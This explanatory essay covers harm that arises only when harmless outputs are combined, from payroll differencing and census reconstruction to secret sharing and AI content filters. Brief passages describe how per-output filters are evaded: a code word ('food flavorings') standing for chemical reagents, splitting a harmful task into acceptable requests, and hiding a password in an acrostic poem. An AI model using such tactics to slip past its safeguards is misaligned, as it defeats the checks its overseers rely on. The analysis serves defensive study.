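# Harm that appears only when harmless outputs are compared or combined

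## Outputs, observers and the filters that check them

Some information becomes harmful only when someone compares two places where it appears. Statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades, because two published tables can together expose a person whom each table hides on its own. The same problem arises with redacted documents, software security updates and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Organisations in all these fields check what they release, but often one item at a time.

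Suppose a firm with 40 employees publishes its total monthly payroll, which is $212,400 in March. One employee leaves at the end of the month, nobody joins, and nobody else's pay changes. The April total is $206,150. Anyone can subtract this from the March total to learn that the employee who left earned $6,250 a month.

Neither total is sensitive on its own, and a careful reviewer could approve either one. The March total averages $5,310 a person, but countless different sets of 40 salaries add up to it, so the person who left might have earned $2,000 or $20,000. The April total does not include that person's pay. The order of publication doesn't matter, because the salary would also have stayed private if the firm had published the April total and held back the March one. In Virtual Labs' online teaching exercise *Statistical Inference Control*, students total the salaries in a database,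 total them again without one employee, and subtract to find that employee's exact salary.

### What counts as an output, and who is looking

An *output* is anything a system or institution gives out, such as a statistic, a document, a chatbot's answer or a version of a program. A new version of an old output counts as another output, and anyone who kept the old version can see what changed. When a software company patches a security flaw, for example, attackers can sometimes work out from the patch how to exploit the flaw, as Anthropic, the developer of Claude, noted when it described the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5.

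Refusing to give an output also reveals information. When a statistical office prints "c" in place of a number, readers learn that the number was risky to publish. When a chatbot declines a question, the user learns that the question isn't allowed and can try a slightly different one. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards against certain requests about building advanced language models, and it kept those safeguards invisible to users. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the company explained that visible safeguards "can be probed", so they have to be robust, and that takes time. Users objected, and Anthropic reversed the decision. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in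 your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a user whose request triggers a filter now gets a notice and, in most cases, an answer from a less capable model.

The *observer* is whoever receives outputs and can compare or combine them. An observer can be more than one person. If one reader has the March payroll figure and another has April's, neither can calculate the difference alone, but they count as a single observer once they share the figures. An observer also doesn't have to intend harm. The UK Government Analysis Function's guidance for producers of official statistics, *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), uses "intruder" for both a journalist looking for a story and a colleague who happens to recognise someone in a table.

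*Side information* is what the observer already knows from elsewhere. Subtracting the payroll totals gives a salary, and the observer knows whose it is because of the farewell party. Side information can also complete a calculation that the outputs alone cannot. Suppose that two people left the firm instead of one, and the total fell by $13,400. The public learns only what the two earned together. But one of them knows that her own salary was $7,150, so she can work out that the other earned $6,250.

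A publisher can rarely know what other people already know about those in a dataset. The Government Analysis Function mentions a club official with a membership list and a person who knows that an acquaintance is in the dataset. It warns that protecting a fully public file of individual records against every such possibility would probably make the file much less useful, to the point where people use it mainly for teaching.

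### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The usual safeguard is a *per-output classifier*, a filter that allows or blocks each output based on that output alone, or sometimes on the output and the request that led to it. The classifier gives each item a score, typically between 0 and 1, for how strongly it resembles the harmful material the filter is meant to catch. The filter blocks any item that scores above a set *threshold*.

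OpenAI offers developers a filter of this kind for text and images. It returns a score for each of 13 categories, such as graphic violence or instructions for self-harm, along with a single yes-or-no flag. OpenAI cautions that a refusal can trigger the flag if it discusses the harmful subject. Accuracy also varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment on a standard measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, based on 2024 tests on public data.

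The same document can pass or fail a filter depending on the threshold. The US State Department uses a classifier to help decide which old diplomatic cables (messages between embassies and Washington) it can make public. Slides published by the National Academies show three cables with scores of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.89, where a score near 1 means that the cable should probably stay secret. With a threshold of 0.5, the first and third would stay secret. With a threshold of 0.9, the third would be released.

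A filter can err by blocking something harmless (a *false positive*) or by letting something harmful through (a *miss*). The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces misses but increases false positives, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both at once requires a better classifier.

Developers often set a filter's threshold by deciding how many false positives they can tolerate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They chose thresholds at which the filters refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. For the finished system, Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over a month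 of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation.

Such figures hold only for the traffic they were measured on. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the earlier generation, reports a false positive rate of 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% on those in GPQA, a much harder set. A working chemist would have found that filter far more obstructive than the average user did. Larger classifiers generally did better on these questions, so the paper treats the problem as one of capability. The false positive rate is also different from the share of all traffic that a filter flags. When Fable 5 came out, The Decoder reported that its filters left over 95% of sessions unaffected. The remaining sessions include both false alarms and requests that Anthropic intended to stop, so the false positive rate can't be worked out from that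 figure.

When a filter's miss could be catastrophic, its developer may deliberately accept many false positives. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the filter stops even though they are very likely harmless. In August 2026 the company rewrote the filter's rules to exempt benign uses in more detail and retrained it. In testing, the retrained filter diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Many biology and cybersecurity queries still go to weaker models under the current version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

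Some filters check slightly more than the output. Attackers had persuaded Anthropic's models to write about "food flavorings" after the conversation had established that the phrase stood for chemical reagents, so the answer looked innocent to anyone who had not read the request. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate filters for requests and answers with one that reads the two together. This closes the gap, but only within a single exchange. A filter that also reads the earlier turns of a conversation is partway to being a monitor with memory, a different kind of safeguard with its own drawbacks.

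### Cables and tables

The results of the State Department's classifier are unusually well documented. A US executive order opens classified records of historical value to the public after 25 years unless a review finds a reason to exempt them. Jeffery Charlston, who runs the department's review programme, described the new method in an article for the American Historical Association (2023). Data scientists trained the software on human decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, tested it on cables from 1997, and then ran it on all 121,536 classified cables from 1998. It marked 72,891 for release and 1,427 for continued secrecy. The other 47,218, which it could not sort, went to human reviewers, so the department in effect uses two thresholds, one for release and one for secrecy.

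In the test on the 1997 cables, 99.29% of the software's decisions to release were correct, compared with 81.43% of its decisions to withhold. This imbalance was deliberate, because a mistaken release is the worse error and people check every decision to withhold. At the same error rate, the software would still wrongly mark roughly 500 of the 1998 cables for release. By June 2024 it had processed 450,000 cables, leaving people with 80% less to review, according to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024).

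"Correct" in these tests means that the software agreed with a human reviewer, and human reviewers often disagree with one another. The National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for access to government records, points out that agencies release more information on appeal about a third of the time, and that an independent panel overrules their declassification decisions in 70% of cases. Appeals probably involve harder documents than the average cable, so the everyday rate of disagreement may be lower. A more basic limitation for combined outputs is that the software scores each cable separately, so two cables that together point to a confidential source could both score close to zero.

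Statistical offices mostly use fixed rules instead of trained classifiers, but they too test a number before deciding whether to publish or suppress it. The simplest rule sets a minimum count. UK law, for instance, requires at least five returns behind any statistic about businesses. Another test, the p% rule, protects against readers who have side information. In an invented example, a table cell gives $154 million as the combined turnover of three firms, which earned $100 million, $50 million and $4 million. The second firm can subtract its own $50 million and conclude that its larger rival earned at most $104 million, which is within 4% of the true figure. Under one version of the rule, the office subtracts the two largest firms' figures from the total and suppresses the cell if the remainder is less than, say, 10% of the largest firm's figure. Here the remainder is $4 million and the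 threshold is $10 million, so the office suppresses the cell.

Minimum counts also help guard against *differencing*, the subtraction of one published statistic from another to isolate a person or small group. Some offices require at least ten people behind every number that researchers take out of a secure data centre, while others accept three. Ritchie (2022) explains that the main reason for going above three is to make differencing less likely. He traces the ten to a laboratory at the UK Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s, where staff ran a simple analysis on randomly generated data. The analysis, now lost, suggested that opportunities for differencing drop very quickly once the minimum passes five or six. A higher minimum may well prevent many accidents, but it would not have protected the payroll, where one total covered 40 people and the other covered 39.

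### From payrolls to language models

Many other cases resemble the payroll example. In health statistics, OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* shows two tables of heart disease, one for the whole population and one for men. Neither contains a revealingly small number, but subtracting one from the other shows that exactly one woman aged 20 to 30 has the disease. When a company deletes someone's data and retrains a machine-learning model, differences between the old and new models may hint at what the data contained. Two offices may black out different passages of the same document, so that a reader with both copies can fill the gaps in one from the other. An attacker can use a security update to find the flaw it repairs while many machines still run the old version. A person who wants a language model's help with a harmful task can split it into requests that are each acceptable,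 then put the answers together.

These are cases of combined harm, meaning that a set of outputs makes the harm possible but no single output does. Adjusting the filter's threshold does little to prevent this in the payroll example. Both totals deserve a score near zero, and a filter strict enough to block the April figure because it is a payroll total would also have to block every other payroll total. This raises the question of whether checking outputs one at a time can ever be enough.

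## What it means for harm to lie between outputs

Imagine an ideal reviewer who can look at any set of outputs and say correctly whether it would let a given observer do a particular harm. The reviewer passes the March payroll total, passes the April total, and fails the two together. That pattern defines *combined harm*. If T is the reviewer's test and K is the observer's side information, the outputs x₁ to xₙ cause combined harm when

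T({xᵢ}, K) = pass for every i, but T({x₁, …, xₙ}, K) = fail.

The reviewer has to be ideal because real filters make mistakes. If a filter passes a document that is dangerous on its own, that is an ordinary miss that a better filter could have caught. K also has to exclude the outputs in the set. Otherwise the April total would count as harmful alone for anyone who had kept the March total, and the definition would rule out combined harm.

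The US government has used nearly the same definition in classifying state secrets. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it revealed an additional association or relationship that itself deserved secrecy and that the individual items did not already reveal.

The payroll is a case of *harm by comparison*, which comes from what differs between two versions of the same thing. Subtracting one total from the other cancels out the 39 salaries they share and reveals the remaining one. *Harm by assembly* comes from putting different pieces together. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in *Inference and Aggregation Issues In Secure Database Management Systems*, a report for the US National Computer Security Center, describe a communications network whose operators treat news of any one broken circuit as harmless. An adversary who knows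 about one or two broken circuits can't do much, but one who knows about all of them may find that the whole network temporarily depends on a single link.

The distinction matters in practice because a publisher worried about comparison knows to check earlier versions of what it is about to release, while the missing piece of an assembly could be anywhere.

### A secret split into two random shares

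Cryptographers deliberately create outputs that reveal a secret only when combined, and the effect is simple enough to calculate. Suppose the secret is four binary digits, 1011, and an outsider considers all 16 possibilities equally likely. Four coin tosses give the first share, say 0110. The second share is a copy of the secret with each digit flipped wherever the first share has a 1, which gives 1101. Anyone with both shares can undo the flips and recover 1011.

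The first share is only a record of coin tosses, so an outsider learns nothing from it. The second share was made from the secret, but it also reveals nothing on its own. If the secret had been 0000, the tosses 1101 would have produced the same share, and if it had been 1111, the tosses 0010 would have. Each of the 16 possible secrets has exactly one matching set of tosses, and all sets of tosses are equally likely, so someone who holds only the second share still faces 16 equally likely secrets. This is the *one-time pad*, a cipher in which the random share is the key and the other share is the encrypted message.

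*Mutual information* puts a number on this. It measures how much, on average, seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, so 16 equally likely secrets amount to four bits of uncertainty. Write H(S) for the uncertainty about the secret S before seeing anything, and H(S | A) for what remains after seeing the first share, A. The mutual information between them is the difference:

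I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A) = 4 − 4 = 0 bits.

The calculation is the same for the second share, B, so I(S; B) is also 0. With both shares, only one candidate remains and the uncertainty drops to zero, so I(S; A, B) = 4 − 0 = 4 bits. All of the information about S is therefore in the relation between the shares.

The same cipher can also cause harm when two of its outputs are compared. Suppose someone encrypts a second secret, 0011, with the same coin tosses, which gives 0101. This differs from the first encrypted message, 1101, only in the first digit, so the two secrets must also differ only in the first digit. An eavesdropper learns this without ever seeing the key, although each message alone is still perfectly random.

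Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a secret into any number of pieces so that any k of them recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing. He imagined a company whose cheques need three executives' signatures. Each executive carries a card with one piece of the company's signing key, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices to forge a cheque.

Shamir's method hides the secret in a curve. When two pieces are enough to recover the secret, the curve is a straight line whose height at zero is the secret and whose slope is random. Suppose the secret is 11, the slope is 5, and numbers wrap around so that 17 becomes 0. The heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are then 16, 4 and 9, and these are the pieces. Someone with only the first piece can draw a line through it for every possible secret, and all of those secrets are equally likely. A second piece fixes the line and so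 reveals the secret. To require three pieces, Shamir uses a curve with one more random coefficient. Any two pieces then fit every secret equally well, so a reviewer who compared the outputs in pairs would find nothing.

In real cases, a single output usually reveals some information. The March payroll total, for example, shows at least that the salary of the person who left was no more than $212,400. Mutual information also measures only the amount of information, not what it is about, so one bit giving someone's HIV test result counts for less than four bits giving the last digit of a lottery ticket. The definition of combined harm therefore relies on a judgement about what an observer could do, and zero information in each part is the extreme case. Similarly, *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) looks at whether an adversary can work out a particular yes-or-no fact from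 a language model's harmless outputs.

### Can harmless pieces add up to harm?

Some specialists in government secrecy have denied that harmless items can become harmful when combined. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article for people who classify documents, argues that releasing an unclassified item does no damage to national security, by definition, so the total damage is still zero however many such items someone compiles.

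Secret sharing shows that the combined damage from separate items need not equal the sum of the damage from each, just as two shares that each reveal zero bits of a secret can together reveal four. The chapter has a better argument in a rule sometimes called the keystone principle, which the US Department of Energy's guidance treats as basic. It forbids officials to divide classified information so finely that every component is unclassified. Under this rule, if a set of unclassified items reveals a secret, someone should have withheld at least one of them.

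This remedy often works, but neither payroll total stands out as the keystone, since withholding either one would be enough. An official can find the piece to withhold only by considering the whole set, and a review of single items skips that step. This is more or less the chapter's position, since its guidance is that classifiers should assume every reader is an expert who knows all the related unclassified material.

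Its practical objection is harder to answer. Classifying a compilation as secret is futile if an adversary can still collect the pieces one by one. This problem arose in a US court case over a newspaper reporter's request for readiness ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units. An Army regulation stated that the ratings for a single unit were unclassified, but the Army refused the request, arguing among other things that the full list was sensitive. A district court ordered the release, noting that different people could have requested the ratings one unit at a time. In 1982 an appeals court reversed that decision, deferring to the Army's reading of its own regulation. The Army had meanwhile rewritten the regulation to classify the rating of each single unit, broadly in line with the keystone principle.

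However, an organisation can't keep every broken circuit secret and still get the circuits repaired. Ashby and colleagues describe rules that protect only the collection as a compromise between secrecy and getting work done, but acknowledge that some researchers consider such rules fundamentally unsound. Both sides can be right, because the harm in the collection is real but a label on the collection may do little to prevent it.

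### Requirements that no single run can break

Computer scientists faced a related problem when they tried to define what it means for a program to keep a secret. A *run* is the full record of what a program did on one occasion. Many security requirements apply to one run at a time. For example, a single bad run is enough to prove that a program broke the rule "Never write to the network after reading a file."

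*Noninterference* requires that secret inputs make no difference to public outputs. Suppose a hospital's booking page takes a patient's confidential diagnosis as an input and publicly displays the next free appointment. In one run, the diagnosis is asthma and the page shows Tuesday. This run alone is no evidence of a leak, because the page might show Tuesday whatever the diagnosis. In another run, with the same public inputs, the diagnosis is cancer and the page shows Thursday. This run alone is no evidence either, because the page might always show Thursday. The two runs together prove that the diagnosis affects the display.

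Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave requirements of this kind a general theory. A requirement on single runs is a list of the runs that are allowed, and a system satisfies it if every one of its runs is on the list. A *hyperproperty* is a list of allowed systems, where each system is itself a whole set of runs. Anyone can restate a single-run requirement as a hyperproperty, but noninterference has no equivalent in terms of single runs. For a system without randomness, it amounts to this condition on every pair of runs r and r′:

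if r and r′ have the same public inputs, then r and r′ have the same public outputs.

A hyperproperty need not involve secrecy. For example, a promise that a website's average response time over all runs will stay below one second is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Every rule about the flow of secret information that Clarkson and Schneider examined was also a hyperproperty rather than a requirement on single runs. They call this only suggestive, because researchers have no agreed definition of an information-flow rule.

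They also sorted hyperproperties by how many runs it takes to expose a violation. Two runs are enough for the hospital page. If a system holds a secret in k shares and can output one share per run, proving that it has given away the whole secret takes k runs. The rule "never output all the shares of any secret" covers every possible k, so no fixed number of runs is always enough. A secret could always be split into one more share than that number. This matters for filters, which can compare only a limited number of outputs.

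When the number of runs is fixed, an inspector can restate a requirement on several runs as a requirement on one. For two runs, the inspector treats two copies of the system running side by side as a single, larger system. One run of the larger system contains two runs of the original, so one record is enough to show the leak. Similarly, if the firm prints both payroll totals on one page, the page is a single output, and a reviewer who subtracts one total from the other could reject it. Whether harm lies between outputs or within one therefore depends partly on what counts as one output.

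A leak in this sense is not always combined harm. Noninterference covers everything a system could do, whether or not anyone is watching, while combined harm requires an observer who has the outputs. An observer also may not need the second output. Someone who knows that the hospital's page shows Thursday only to cancer patients learns the diagnosis from a single look, without needing a second run for comparison.

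### Why the definition doesn't cover everything

Almost any piece of knowledge can contribute to some harm. For example, someone who works out a person's salary by subtracting one payroll total from another is using arithmetic taught in primary-school textbooks. If a definition counted those textbooks as part of the harm, a censor could use it to justify withholding almost anything.

Lawyers have argued for years over the *mosaic theory*, the idea that seemingly insignificant facts can become significant in combination. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, considers this idea uncontroversial as a statement about the world. In national security disputes, however, people usually use it as an argument, for example in cases about withholding information. Any document could contain the fact that makes others significant, and it is hard for the person requesting the document to show that it doesn't.

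The ideal reviewer should look at *marginal contribution*, which is what an observer can do with a set of outputs but not without it. This takes three comparisons. The observer must be unable to do the harm with side information alone, able to do it with the set added, and unable to do it if any one output is then removed. The last comparison excludes the textbook, because everyone interested in the firm's payroll can already subtract. It also excludes the firm's canteen menu, because the calculation works without it, but keeps the March total, because the observer can't do the calculation without that figure.

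Marginal contribution doesn't settle every question of degree. *Classification of Compilations of Information* cites a puzzle in which the location of one American missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are secret. Nobody could say whether a list of 23 locations, or of 499, was secret. The answer depends on how the harm grows as locations are added. Perhaps each location gives an attacker one more target and so adds a five-hundredth of the harm. Each would then pass a test with a threshold, and the set would fail, so this is combined harm under the definition. It is a mild form, because a reviewer could give each location a small score and keep a running total. But if the harm appears only when the list is complete, because the attacker must destroy every silo at once, the score for each location might be close to zero, as in the extreme case of secret shares, and a reviewer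 keeping a running total would get no warning.

### Borderline cases

Suppose the firm publishes its two payroll totals and, by accident, a list of everyone's salaries. The list is harmful on its own, so the three outputs together don't meet the definition of combined harm. But the two totals still meet it as a pair. Blocking the list would leave that harm in place, so a reviewer needs to test smaller groups of outputs as well as the full set.

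If a user spends twenty turns persuading a chatbot and finally gets complete instructions for something dangerous, the harm is in the final answer alone. That answer would be harmful even if read by someone who never saw the earlier turns, which matter only as the means of obtaining it. The harm is combined if each answer supplies one part of the instructions and none contains the whole. If the user then asks for a summary and the chatbot joins the parts, the summary is itself a harmful output.

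Suppose a chatbot writes a pleasant poem in which the first letters of the lines spell out a password. The harm lies within that single output, because a reader who knows the trick needs nothing else, and a filter that passes the poem has missed something in it. If the letters were encrypted and a later poem contained the key, the harm would appear only when the two poems were combined, like the two shares of a secret.

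Hidden messages also differ from most combined harm in being deliberate. Ashby and colleagues contrast *covert channels*, in which someone or something with access to a secret deliberately signals it to the outside, with inferences from ordinary data. At the payroll firm, an accountant published a correct total each month, and people could infer confidential information from the totals even though nobody at the firm was signalling.

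If facts that are already public form a harmful set, the combined harm existed before anyone compiled them. The compilation is a single output, which a reviewer can judge by how much it adds to what was already public. *Classification of Compilations of Information* would leave it unclassified if the compiler contributed no expertise, as when a clerk draws a map of land ownership from public records. The chapter considers and rejects an exception for compilations that take great effort, though it mentions that officials on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, used 15 person-years of work as a guideline in declassification. Rejecting the exception seems too strict as a view of harm, whatever its merits as a rule for classifiers. An observer who doesn't have 15 person-years to spare can use the finished compilation to do something that was previously out of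 reach, whereas a compilation that saves an afternoon in a library adds very little.

The last difficulty is an output that is harmful only when read by someone with unusual side information. Suppose a hospital publishes an anonymous account of a patient who lost a finger to a garden shredder and later developed depression. Most readers won't recognise the patient, but the neighbour who called the ambulance will, and so learns about the depression. For that observer the account fails the test alone, so the harm isn't combined. The neighbour did put two things together, but only one of them was an output. The harm would be combined if the hospital had also published the ambulance log and a stranger had matched it to the account.

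In the payroll with two leavers, the harm does come from combining the outputs, but only for some readers. One leaver can work out her colleague's salary from her own and the two totals, though she needs both totals. The public can't work it out even with both. A publisher therefore can't say whether a set of outputs is safe without specifying who will read it. Ashby and colleagues say that many database security researchers dealt with this by assuming that an adversary knows only what the database contains, but point out that real adversaries also use common knowledge and expertise in the field.

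## Recovering one person's data by subtraction

A medical database answers questions about how many patients have a condition, but never about a named patient. Someone who knows that Mr X is in the database asks how many people carry the sickle cell trait, and the answer is 412. The same person then asks how many people not named X carry it. The answer is 411, so Mr X has the trait.

Apart from the invented numbers, this example comes from Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*. Two common suggestions for protecting data would not prevent the leak. A ban on questions about small groups would allow both questions, since each covers almost everyone in the database. Encrypting the records would not help, because the leak comes from the database working correctly. Unlike the payroll firm, which leaked a salary only because somebody happened to leave, the database here can leak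 data whenever an observer creates the difference by choosing the questions.

### Why minimum group sizes fail

A database with a minimum group size also needs a maximum, to block questions about everyone except one person. In their 1979 paper *The Tracker*, Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed that the two limits together still fail.

Denning and colleagues give the example of an invented university college with 12 employees. Its database refuses any question about fewer than two people or more than ten. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so nobody can ask directly for the total salary of female computer science professors. But an observer can ask for the total salary of all five women ($90,000) and of the four who aren't computer science professors ($75,000). The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The other four women make both groups large enough to ask about, and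 their salaries cancel out in the subtraction. Denning and colleagues call this padding group a *tracker*.

This tracker works only for Dodd, but a *general tracker* works for everyone in the database. In the example, the group "men" is a general tracker. The men earn $104,000 and the women earn $90,000, for a total of $194,000. The observer now asks for two more totals. The men plus any female computer science professors earn $119,000, and the women plus any female computer science professors earn $90,000. These add up to $209,000. Together they include Dodd twice and every other employee once, so the extra $15,000 is her salary. The observer can learn about someone else by replacing "female computer science professors" with a description of that person and keeping "men" as the tracker.

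If the database has n records and a minimum group size of k, any group of between 2k and n − 2k people is a general tracker. One always exists if the database has at least 4k records and its categories divide people into at least 2k + 1 kinds. For a minimum of ten, this requires 40 records and 21 kinds of people, and almost any useful database has more. Raising the minimum above a quarter of the database rules out general trackers, but Denning and colleagues found a version with two padding groups that can work with a minimum of up to a third. A database with a minimum that high would be of use to few researchers, because it would answer only questions about groups containing between one third and two thirds of the people in it.

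Trackers work only if the answers are exact, the data stay the same while the observer asks, and the observer is free to define groups. A statistical office that prints a fixed set of tables chooses the groups itself. It can still publish two tables that differ by one person, but it has a chance to look for them first. Checking is harder for a database that answers users' own questions. OpenDP's *Differencing Attack*, a tutorial from an open-source privacy project, points out that a question about everyone except one person need not look suspicious, because an ordinary description can happen to leave out exactly one person. It adds that nobody can anticipate, in general, which more complex combinations of questions would expose someone.

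### How much noise is enough?

If the database adds random noise to each count, so that it could be off by a few people, an observer can learn little from the one-person difference between 412 and 411. But if the noise is fresh each time, the observer can ask the same question repeatedly and average the answers. Dwork explains that storing the first answer and repeating it doesn't solve the problem, because the observer can rephrase the question and a computer can't always recognise that two questions are equivalent.

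In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors fail even if the observer never repeats a question. Suppose that a database holds one secret yes-or-no fact about each of n people, such as whether they have HIV. The observer knows enough about these people to tell them apart and can ask how many members of a group have a "yes". Every answer is within E of the true count. The observer can then work out nearly everyone's secret, with these limits on the number of mistakes:

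| Groups the observer asks about | Number of people the observer may get wrong |
|---|---|
| All 2ⁿ possible groups | At most 4E |
| A number of random groups proportional to n | With high probability, at most a constant times E² |

With 1,000 people and errors of up to 50 in each answer, the first result guarantees that the observer gets at least 800 people right. The observer looks for any list of secrets that matches every answer to within 50. At least one such list exists, because the true one qualifies. Among the people whose true secret is "no", the true count of "yes" is zero, so the database's answer for this group was at most 50. The observer's list must match that answer to within 50, so it contains at most 100 false "yes" entries. By the same reasoning, it contains at most 100 false "no" entries among the people whose true secret is "yes". The observer doesn't know who is in these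 two groups, but has asked about every possible group, including these.

The first result is impractical because it requires too many questions. Even the payroll firm, with 40 employees, has about 1.1 trillion possible groups. The second result is practical because it needs far fewer questions and a computer can do the calculation efficiently, but it requires more accurate answers. A list that is wrong about m people will typically miscount a random group by about √m, because the false "yes" and false "no" entries mostly cancel, as heads and tails do in a run of coin tosses. But a list that fits the answers can't be off by more than 2E for any group, so √m can't be much larger than 2E, and m can't be much larger than 4E².

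The observer therefore gets almost everyone right when E is much smaller than the square root of n, which is 100 for a database of 10,000 people. If those people are a random sample of a larger population, chance alone also makes counts vary by on the order of 100. Researchers would like any noise added for privacy to be smaller than that, but the theorem shows that such small noise can't protect privacy when a large number of arbitrary questions are answered. Dwork notes that the original proof needed slightly more questions, n(log n)², and that a later one needed only a constant multiple of n. The later attack works even when more than a fifth of the answers are wildly wrong.

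The theorem covers questions about random groups and many sets of questions that resemble them, but some questions are safer. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) mentions that much less noise is enough for histograms, in which each person counts towards only one bar. It also warns that preventing reconstruction does not always protect privacy. A database that discarded a random half of its records and answered from the rest would prevent anyone from recovering 75% of the secrets, but it could expose everyone in the half it kept.

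A high success rate can also be misleading. If only one person in ten has a condition, guessing "no" for everyone is right 90% of the time without any data, which beats the 800 out of 1,000 above. Dinur and Nissim's result doesn't rely on such guessing, because it holds for every possible list of secrets, including one made by tossing coins. With real data, an attack's success rate must be compared with the rate that guessing would achieve.

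The theorem is worrying for anyone who checks outputs one at a time, because no single answer causes the harm. Each is a slightly inaccurate count of a large group. How much noise is safe depends on how many other questions the database answers, which a reviewer can't see from a single answer. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, adds that an office can't safely publish one noisy table accurate enough for any later analysis, even if researchers only ever use it to answer a few questions. The theorem also led to differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of a published result.

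### Tests of a commercial system

Diffix, a product of the German startup Aircloak, was designed to do better in practice than the theory seemed to allow. It sat between analysts and a private database, answered an unlimited number of questions and added relatively little noise to the answers. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2019) reports that Aircloak said it was working with Telefonica, DZ Bank and Cisco, and that the designers claimed the results were anonymous and so fell outside European data protection law.

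The noise was "sticky": the same condition in a question always received the same noise, so observers couldn't average it away. Part of the noise also depended on which people matched the question, and Diffix suppressed answers about very small groups. A count of men aged 37 in one postcode would typically have been off by two or three people. Each extra condition added more noise, so an observer who picked out a random group of 500 people one by one would have faced errors of around 30. That is about the square root of 1,000, which is roughly where the practical version of Dinur and Nissim's result stops working for a database of 1,000 people.

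Aircloak paid outsiders to look for weaknesses, and three teams published successful attacks:

| Test | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Nissim, 2017–18 | Status of 455 loans | All 455 correct |
| Gadotti and colleagues, 2019 | A private attribute in four real datasets | 93.3% to 97.1% correct, for at least 93% of people |
| Dick, Joseph and Schutzman, 2020 | Cash or card payment for about 450 taxi rides | Over 95% correct |

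The first and third teams took part in Aircloak's bounty programme and used reconstruction in Dinur and Nissim's style. They avoided most of the noise by finding short conditions that happened to select an apparently random half of the records. The third team also recovered whole social security numbers for about 90% of the records in a test. Gadotti and colleagues targeted one person at a time. Their central finding was that the noise itself carried information about the people in a group, because some of it depended on who was in the group. Their attack took a median of 304 questions per person. A shorter version used at most 32 and was right 91.7% of the time, though it covered only 55.4% of people. A cap on the number of questions would have needed to be very low to prevent that version.

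The attackers already knew other details about the people in the data, such as an account number or several personal attributes, and the bounty teams worked on small slices of a database. An outsider might lack these advantages, but Diffix was meant to protect people against well-informed analysts. Aircloak responded to both bounty attacks by banning the kinds of question they relied on. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice*, praise the company's openness but describe the pattern as an arms race that may never end. Some of them carried out the attacks, so they are not neutral, but the second bounty attack did succeed after Aircloak had blocked the first.

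### Rebuilding the 2010 US census

The largest test used real published tables. The US Census Bureau released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single *blocks*, the smallest census areas, which can have just one resident. It was much more cautious with individual records, giving researchers only a 10% sample, with no area smaller than 100,000 people. To protect privacy in the tables, the Bureau relied mainly on combining people into totals and swapping some households' records between places.

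*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), a study by Census Bureau staff and outside collaborators, tested whether the tables were safer than the records. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, one table shows that the only resident is white, another that this person is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he isn't Hispanic. Combining the tables by hand takes a minute and gives his census record, which the Bureau would not have published.

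For larger blocks, the researchers used software to find sets of records that would produce 34 of the 180 published sets of tables, covering sex, age, race and ethnicity. In one block in Alabama, exactly one set of 16 records fits. To see how common this is, they calculated the most that any two sets of records fitting a block's tables could differ. The answer was zero in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. This calculation doesn't require confidential data, so an outsider can know which blocks they have rebuilt perfectly.

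The study also shows how the danger grows with each release. An earlier version of the study used 32 sets of tables and determined the records of 82.9 million people. Adding two tables about race raised that number by 14.3 million. A reviewer could not have predicted this increase by looking at either table alone.

Even a perfect reconstruction gives most adults' ages only in ranges, such as 25 to 29, because the block tables report them that way. It also recovers the records as they stood after the Bureau had swapped some households, so it can be wrong about a particular person.

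### What counts as a correct match?

The reconstructed records have no names. To add them, an observer would need another list with people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. Matching the two would reveal the race and ethnicity each person had reported. In 2021 the Bureau estimated that an observer with a perfect list could correctly identify 179 million people, 58% of the population. *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, reports that John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming." Critics disputed them on two grounds.

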